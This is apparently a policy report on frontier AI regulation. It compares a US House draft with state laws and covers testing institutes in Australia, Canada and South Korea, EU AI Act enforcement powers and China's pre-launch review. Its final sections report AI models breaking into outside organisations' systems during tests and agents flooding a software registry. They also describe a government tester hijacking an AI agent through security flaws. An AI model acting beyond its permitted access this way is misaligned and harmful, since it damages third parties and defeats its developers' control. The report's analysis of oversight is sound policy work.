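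- **Incidents:** report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and those that put people in imminent danger to law enforcement within 24 hours.

The last two would also apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue under the federal law.

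The auditors would judge whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. The draft treats a framework as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which gives auditors wide discretion. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor, denying it access or breaking its own framework. An unfavourable audit would not in itself be an offence, and a developer whose framework was found inadequate would mainly have to report how it planned to respond. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules on risk thresholds, but its authority to do so would expire after three years.

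The draft would also bar federal, state and local authorities from regulating a company's activity using information the company gave CAISI. Companies would probably share more with testers under this protection. But if documents handed over for a voluntary test showed that a company's published risk report was misleading, an attorney general might know of the violation and be unable to use the best evidence of it. The draft is unclear about whether this protection also covers audit reports, which CAISI would have to review and, where necessary, refer for enforcement.

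The preemption clause would cover any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would exempt common-law claims for damages, rules on activities at or after a model's release, and general laws such as those on civil rights or consumer protection. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect the three frontier laws most but warns that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. For example, SB 53's framework duty concerns how a company builds and assesses models, but its model report is due at release, so California could argue that the report requirement survives.

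*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the three frontier laws among those the draft would "federalize", meaning that Congress would adopt their standards nationally. It also lists two other California laws that the draft would preempt. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would override in part, requires large AI services to watermark generated images, audio and video. The federal replacement for watermarking would be voluntary standards from NIST, so in that case the draft would exchange a duty for technical guidance.

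### A developer that tests well and publishes nothing

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue gives CAISI a new frontier model, and CAISI's staff find nothing alarming. The company then releases the model without ever having published a safety framework.

| Rules that apply | Is the missing framework a violation? |
|---|---|
| California law now | Yes, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
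| OpenAI's August 2025 proposal to California | No, because the company has an agreement with CAISI |
| OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, if enacted | Yes, with a penalty for Congress to decide |
| House draft, first year | Probably not |
| House draft, second and third years | Yes, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day |
| House draft, after three years without renewal | Not under federal law, but state law could apply again |

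In California today, a good test result might help a company show that its model was safe, but it is not a defence, because the offence is failing to publish.

The House draft is weakest in its first year, because preemption would begin on enactment but the federal framework would not be due until a year later. During that year, neither California nor the federal government could enforce a framework requirement. Khan's warning about the order of events in OpenAI's blueprint therefore applies to the House draft too. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

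From the second year, the federal rule could be harsher than California's. If the company went 100 days without a framework, it could owe up to $100 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the whole period as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's penalties may be weaker than the states' when there are several violations on the same day, because state officials might be able to penalise each one. A good result from CAISI would again be no defence, and the ban on using companies' information would not protect the company, since anyone can see that it has published no framework.

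The federal duties and preemption would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The framework and audit requirements would therefore apply for only about two years. State laws would probably become enforceable again once preemption expired, because preemption suspends state laws without repealing them.

### The case for one standard and the case against the exchange

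Supporters of a national standard argue that the most serious AI risks cross state lines and that the federal government has expertise no state can match. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the House draft, said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that without a clear statute, governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced systems.

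So far, the argument that state laws form a burdensome patchwork is weak for frontier safety. The three state laws use similar definitions and require similar documents, and OpenAI's own blueprint describes them as an emerging consensus. Where they differ, a developer could meet most of the requirements by reporting incidents on the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor, as Illinois requires. Compliance costs could rise if more states pass laws and their definitions diverge. CSIS lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

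A federal law would also apply to developers wherever they do business in the country, so it would protect people in states that have no frontier AI law. The House draft would require audits nationwide, which only Illinois requires now.

The frontier provisions of the House draft would replace state duties with federal ones that are mostly similar and in some respects stronger. Opponents worry that Congress would remove state duties and leave federal testing in their place, which describes OpenAI's 2025 proposals well but not these provisions. The more convincing objection to the draft is that preemption would stop states from experimenting with future laws, since state experiments have already improved the federal proposals. Compulsory audits failed in New York and California before Illinois adopted them. If the ten-year pause had become law in 2025, Illinois might never have tried, and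 Congress would have had no state example to build on.

States have also favoured duties that do not depend on good tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. When a company publishes its framework, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did.

### Competing bills and the new Congress

Two Senate proposals would make federal testing compulsory. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over information on request, potentially including the model's weights and training data. This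 would give the department the power of access that CAISI would still lack under the House draft. However, developers that cooperated would not have to achieve a particular result in the tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point AI safety framework on 7 October 2026. Under it, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and government and private testers would check the models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, including unsafe self-improvement by a model. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that the framework had no legislative text. A committee aide said enforcement was still to be negotiated but could include civil or criminal penalties.

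Earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill to give NIST's AI centre a statutory basis and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Roll Call links her move to binding standards later that year to the sharp rise in safety concerns during those months. The move fits the view that testing is a step towards law, but experience of running the voluntary scheme cannot explain it, because the bill had not become law.

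The House draft faced opposition from the start. The House Democrats' commission on AI dismissed it as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get through committee or the House.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then, including Hawley and Blumenthal's, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a better chance of becoming a bill. House Democrats who thought the Obernolte-Trahan draft too weak will also have more say over what replaces it.

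Democrats will still need Trump's signature to enact a compulsory testing bill, and his administration has sought to preempt state AI laws since 2025. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair until January, told reporters that a federal standard would have to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, though he also wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. Democrats will therefore probably have to accept some limits on state law.

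## Australia, Canada and South Korea: new institutes and the fate of their bills

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia, Canada and South Korea backed a plan for a network of public testing institutes. All three were also working on binding rules for AI. South Korea passed its law a month after opening its institute, while Canada's bill lapsed eight weeks after its institute opened. Australia shelved its proposed rules a week after announcing an institute, then returned to binding regulation within a year.

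### Australia shelves its guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published a proposals paper on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. One would have required developers to test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment and issued a voluntary standard in the meantime. Husic said Australians wanted stronger protections.

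Australia officially pursued both the institute and the guardrails for more than a year. Four months before the paper came out, the government had promised in Seoul to set up the institute, so ministers did not devise it as a replacement for the guardrails.

Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had established where existing law fell short.

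The new industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced the institute on 25 November 2025 with his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. In the transcript, Ayres' *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), Charlton told reporters that any rules made that day "will unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time", while the institute was "an evolving capability" that would keep learning. Charlton was arguing that testing was a better tool than rules, much as Sunak had in Britain two years earlier.

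The written announcement that day, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), was less dismissive of law. In it, the ministers said the institute would advise the government on where legislation might need updating.

The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI and presented the institute as a way "to support this approach". Regulators would report gaps in the law to the institute, and the government promised to intervene if more regulation was needed. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* noted that this replaced the previous year's mandatory guardrails. Journalists disagreed about whether the guardrails had been abandoned. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of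 national plan*, wrote both that Labor had "dumped" them and that it had paused work on them, and added that this was what business wanted.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a briefing to ministers that the government later released, had linked the two announcements. It said that the plan would set out the government's position on regulating AI, with the institute as "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach". The department treated a testing body as part of regulation while the government was setting aside the rules it had proposed.

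### An institute without powers

A second briefing in the same release, from February 2026, described the institute the ministers had funded. It would be a branch of the industry department and would receive A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year. One of its four teams would test advanced AI systems. The others would track emerging risks, advise government agencies, and check what regulators did about the risks the institute had found.

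The February briefing also said that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. In November, ministers had promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The December plan said only that it would help existing regulators ensure compliance.

The institute took several months to get going. Officials expected it to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. In March it was still recruiting, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026). They thought the government's whole safety plan amounted to little more than a single bullet point, and noted that the government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. The Australian MP Kate Chaney wrote in *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) that the institute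 was fully operational by July. Fraser (2026) noted that month that its general manager had only recently been appointed.

For the first half of 2026, Australia had neither the guardrails nor a fully established testing body. The plan's commitment to respond to new risks depended on existing regulators and an institute that was still hiring.

### Australia returns to binding rules

In early July 2026, Charlton indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, seven months after he had argued that rules would soon be out of date. He still cited the institute, but now as one part of the response.

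On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a single framework of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* contrasted this with the government's 2025 decision to drop plans for a dedicated AI act. Albanese's speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), gave two main reasons for acting early: governments had waited too long to limit social media, and AI companies needed Australian land and energy, which gave Australia bargaining power it would lose once they had built their data centres.

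These first standards mostly concerned electricity, water, planning and copyright. The accompanying press release, also called *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton), mentioned safety requirements without describing them and gave early 2027 as the expected date for legislation. Albanese said that his government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia could lose investment by doing so.

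Then in September OpenAI told the government that one of its models had broken into a health statistics portal in June. Albanese ordered a review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure late and poorly handled. The reviewers argued that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". They still wanted close cooperation with developers, including staff exchanges, "underpinned by requirements" to share information promptly.

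The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The same day Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and legal standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

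- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cyber security incidents to the government
- permit independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change with the technology

The regulator could impose heavy penalties. If the duty to reduce risks lets officials order a fix, the plan would therefore give the state four of the five powers that voluntary testers lack. The announced measures do not include the fifth, the power to halt a release.

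The last duty on the list meets Charlton's 2025 objection, as long as officials can revise the standards without a new statute.

Compulsory assessment would also give Australia's testers work that a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said independent assessment of AI models was important (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The institute, the new regulator or private evaluators could carry out those assessments.

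Australia has the same jurisdiction problem as Britain, since companies develop most frontier models elsewhere. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, which meant attracting the computers that train models. The review also recommended encouraging developers to do research and training in Australia to increase the government's leverage. Wanting to attract these companies gives ministers a reason to make the rules tolerable to them.

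### Canada's bill lapses

Canada proposed a law well before it planned an institute. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It would have let the minister order an audit or make a company stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. For some breaches, fines could have reached C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

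The 2024 federal budget gave C$50 million over five years to a Canadian AI Safety Institute, and C$5.1 million for the office of a planned AI and data commissioner to begin enforcing AIDA. The government probably did not mean the institute to replace the bill, since it would then have had little reason to fund the bill's enforcement.

Canada's institute opened on 12 November 2024. It funds and conducts research, partly through the National Research Council, and has no power to make companies hand over models. By then, Bill C-27 had been with a House of Commons committee for more than a year. The bill's 2022 text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and the government had to propose extensive amendments, including some to cover general-purpose AI.

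On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. This ended the session, and every government bill that had not passed lapsed, including AIDA. Its end therefore had nothing to do with the institute.

The decision not to revive AIDA is more relevant. After winning the April 2025 election, Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June, Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and would not revive AIDA as a whole, though he left room for narrower rules on privacy and data. He wanted to focus on economic benefits, and he doubted that constraints would work while the United States and China did not want them. None of these reasons depended on Canada having an institute, although its existence may have made the decision easier to defend.

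### South Korea writes its institute into law

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

Members of the assembly had been introducing AI bills since 2020, and the act merged 19 of them. The plan for an institute shaped the act, because Article 12 allows the science minister to operate one and lists its tasks, including analysing AI risks, developing evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting the safety duties in Article 32. The institute's test results cannot have shaped the text, because the science committee approved it the day before the institute opened.

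Those duties fall on developers whose systems exceed the government's threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. They must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to end a violation. The institute supplies expertise but does not enforce the act.

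The penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to end a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would have more reason to fear the order itself or the publicity than the fine. Even so, South Korea shows that legislators can give a new testing institute a defined place in binding law.

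### Timing, stated reasons and causes

| | Australia | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute announced or opened | Announced 25 November 2025 | Opened 12 November 2024 | Opened 27 November 2024 |
| Budget | A$29.8 million over four years | C$50 million over five years | No amount fixed in the act |
| Institute's power over companies | None | None | None of its own; it supports the ministry |
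| Binding law | Bill expected in early 2027 | AIDA lapsed on 6 January 2025 | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The parliamentary record does not support the idea that a new institute helped to pass South Korea's law or defeat Canada's bill, though the dates alone would suggest both. The Korean bill had already cleared committee when the country's institute opened, and the Canadian bill fell with the rest of the government's programme.

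Australia was the only one of the three countries where a minister publicly contrasted the institute with rules and preferred the institute. What happened there in late 2025 is therefore the best evidence of political substitution among the three. But the Productivity Commission had already given the government a separate reason to pause, businesses had wanted the guardrails stopped, and the minister who proposed them was no longer in the post. The government might well have shelved the guardrails even without an institute to announce.

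Australia's later change of policy counts against a strong version of the displacement argument. The same prime minister, with the same two ministers responsible for AI, moved from relying on existing law to proposing a regulator in less than a year, and the institute did not stop them. It is harder to show that the institute helped. It took part in the review, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, but so did several other agencies. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, not from a test, and Albanese had promised mandatory standards two months earlier.

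A comparison of these three countries cannot show whether testing displaces law, because too much else differed between them. Canada got a new prime minister, Australia got a new industry minister, and South Korea had been drafting its law for four years. The laws also differed, since Canada's AIDA and the Australian guardrails were mainly about high-risk uses of AI, while Australia's 2026 proposal is aimed at frontier developers. The three cases are not independent either. All three countries joined the same network of institutes and watched the same American companies and the same change of policy in Washington, which also affected Britain's delayed bill.

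Australia's bill should provide better evidence than the dates do about whether evaluation substitutes for binding regulation. The evidence will be whether the bill gives the institute a right to examine models or accepts a voluntary agreement with the institute as proof of compliance.

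## The European Union and China: testing as a legal power

While Australia drafts its bill, the European Union and China already have laws that make testing compulsory. The EU requires developers to test their most capable models, and it lets a public office check the results or test the models again. China does not let a company offer a chatbot to the public until officials have reviewed it.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

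The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier AI. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Of the models tracked by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, about fifteen fell between the two thresholds and only three exceeded the higher one, according to CSIS. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add smaller models to the group using criteria such as number of users, access to tools and evaluations of capabilities, so a test result can bring a model under the strictest rules.

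Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

Developers can carry out the evaluations themselves and do not need permission to release a model. In this respect, evaluations under the Act are more like company accounts, which a firm prepares and an authority may inspect, than like drug trials.

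The Act covers more kinds of risk than Trump's executive order, whose threshold measures only hacking. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking alongside loss of control, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

### From a request for documents to a recall

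The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. An official panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Officials can request access through an API, the connection software uses to send a model questions, or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state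 a deadline and the fines for refusing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers a remedy during talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

The Act calls these steps "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million for refusing access. The developer could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, whereas Anthropic had few ways to appeal against the American export controls in June.

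Suppose OpenAI offered Astra in the EU and the Office wanted to follow up AISI's finding that the model attacked outsiders in simulation. The Office could demand OpenAI's own tests for this behaviour and, if they left doubts, run further experiments itself. If the results were bad enough, the Commission could tell OpenAI to change the model, fine it for ignoring that request, or tell it to take Astra off the European market.

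Testing has a legal role in the EU that it lacks in Britain. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act does not set this condition for ordering a recall, but a court would probably expect similar evidence. The Commission will find both powers hard to use if it cannot run convincing tests.

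Timing is a weakness of the European approach. The Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, but it is less certain whether it covers models still in development. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions one reading under which a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development, but enforcement can't begin until launch. If that reading is right, AISI can see a model by agreement weeks before an EU official could demand access to it.

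### A voluntary code with a duty behind it

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how many are enough. Legislators left those details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and civil society groups. The Commission has approved the code, but signing it is voluntary. Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they sign, but those that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply, while non-signatories must show this by other means.

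Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice. In the United States, Meta had no CAISI agreement and so had no federal obligation to let anyone test its models. In the EU, Article 55 still applied to any Meta model above the threshold, and by not signing, the company gave up only the most convenient way to prove compliance.

According to LawAI, the Commission has indicated that companies that sign the code can count on "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign can expect to spend more time explaining their methods.

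The code goes further than the Act on outside testing. CSIS reports that signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find adequate experts. Industry objected that the Act contained no such requirement. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Companies initially judge for themselves whether an exception applies, so the amount of outside testing will depend on how closely the AI Office checks those judgements.

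The code is a form of legal substitution, because following a voluntary document helps a company meet a binding duty. But it is much narrower than what OpenAI requested from California in 2025, which was for a signature on this same code to count as compliance with state law. Signing is not enough in the EU, where a signatory that stops following the code is still subject to Article 55 and to fines.

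### Four months of enforcement

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The powers in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 all took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

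The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cyber security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

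By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the Commission's tone hardened. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

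In October the Office asked the two companies for more information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act reached that far. In November civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

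On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. These would be the first such cases under the Act and could open that month or slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

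In its first four months of enforcement, the Office had used its power to ask questions, but the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the questions may already have made some developers more careful. But the right of access that British MPs want for AISI has existed in the EU since August, and there is no public sign that European testers have used it.

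### When an incident is not "serious"

The duty to report incidents can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages in May.

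It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the May incident. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. If "property" means physical objects, a break-in that damages only data may not meet the definition.

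The Commission has tried to close the gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report such a breach. But neither document binds a court, and a developer could argue that the Act does not cover incidents involving only an unreleased internal model. While that reading remains plausible, the Office still depends partly on companies' goodwill to learn what has gone wrong.

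LawAI suggests clearer definitions and better incentives, such as protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do. A company that fears a fine has a reason not to report a borderline case. These changes would make the binding system a little more like a voluntary one.

### A small staff for large powers

Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. The Commission had aimed for 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025, according to Virkkunen (2025),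 *Answer for question E-001868/25*.

Britain has built a testing institute, AISI, with more than 100 technical experts, but has postponed legislation. The EU has already passed its law and is still looking for testers. The European case shows that a legislature can impose duties on developers before it has a mature testing institute, but that doing so does not quickly produce one.

Hiring rules are part of the reason. Staff have to be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said in the article that even if the Office had the money to hire more people, it would be drawing on a very small pool of European AI talent.

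The Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside scientists. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become its lead scientific adviser, and it can appoint members of the 60-member scientific panel to evaluate a model. But officials still have to choose the tests, understand the results and defend them against the company's lawyers.

The EU also gained testing capacity and legal access to models only after the first model that alarmed European politicians had appeared. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission could not yet compel the company to give it access. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, so until the Commission gained that power, Europe relied on voluntary cooperation, as Britain did.

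### China's review before launch

Chinese law requires a state check before some AI services launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) explains that they apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes chatbots open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad are exempt.

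Both the company and the state test the model. The provider, or an assessor it hires, runs a prescribed set of tests and sends the results to the regulator's local office. Officials there question the model themselves before the application goes to the national regulator.

China's cyber security standards committee set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard with largely the same requirements took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image. The other four cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

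The provider must prepare at least 2,000 questions and test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. Reviewers must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The provider also tests refusals. In a sample of 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 285. In a sample of 300 that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history, it may refuse no more than 15, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

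If the regulator does not accept the filing, the company cannot lawfully launch the service, but it can change the model and try again. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou company that had failed the first time. The reason was unclear, so the company asked its peers what to change, and it passed the second time. The process took months. A provider that launches without approval risks a warning, an order to correct the violation or suspension of its service.

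Officials use this power routinely. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration.

The assessment includes much less about the dangers that AISI and CAISI look for. The 2024 document advises providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or could help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no passing score for any of them. A model could give acceptable answers to every political question and still be able to take over a company's network.

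### Who chooses the test

The European and Chinese laws both give officials the five powers that a voluntary tester lacks.

| Power | EU, for systemic-risk models | China, for public generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain access and information | Articles 91 and 92 | The provider submits its assessment and officials question the model |
| Set a standard | Article 55, with details in the Code of Practice | Question banks and pass marks |
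| Require a fix | Article 93 | Officials can withhold approval until the provider changes the model |
| Halt a release | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The service cannot launch without approval |
| Penalise | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Warnings, correction orders and suspension |

These powers let officials demand access to a model and attach consequences to a bad result, but they don't determine the quality of the test. Chinese regulators have examined hundreds of services, mostly for risks that have little to do with a model's most dangerous capabilities. The EU's law explicitly covers those capabilities, but its testers have not yet reported an evaluation. AISI has published more about how frontier models behave than public testers in either the EU or China have.

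Legal powers do not make testers independent. Chinese officials do not need a company's goodwill, but they answer to a government that wants to control what its citizens read. Carvao likens the Chinese review to CAISI's tests because both give the state an early look at powerful models. He warns that an American safety review without clear limits could gradually become a licensing system. The EU's published duties and court review offer some protection against political misuse, but nobody has yet tested them in a dispute over a frontier model.

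In the EU, the greater worry is dependence on the developers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is necessary but that companies still largely define what the Office enforces. They decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Two developers could both report that a model had passed its tests for loss of control, even if one had stopped after 50 runs and the other after 5,000. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible without dictating them.

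Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier companies, where officials could see these choices as developers make them. The AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, so it would have few to send.

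## The AI incidents of 2026: what voluntary testing found and changed

The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, would have little need for the EU's legal powers if they found every serious danger and companies then fixed it. Companies have a good record of fixing the problems they report. But in the summer of 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. A government tester is known to have discovered only one of these incidents, which happened during its own testing.

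### Flaws that companies fixed

On 6 October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with AISI and CAISI. Whittaker summarised them for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, and a regulator with the power to order them could hardly have got them sooner.

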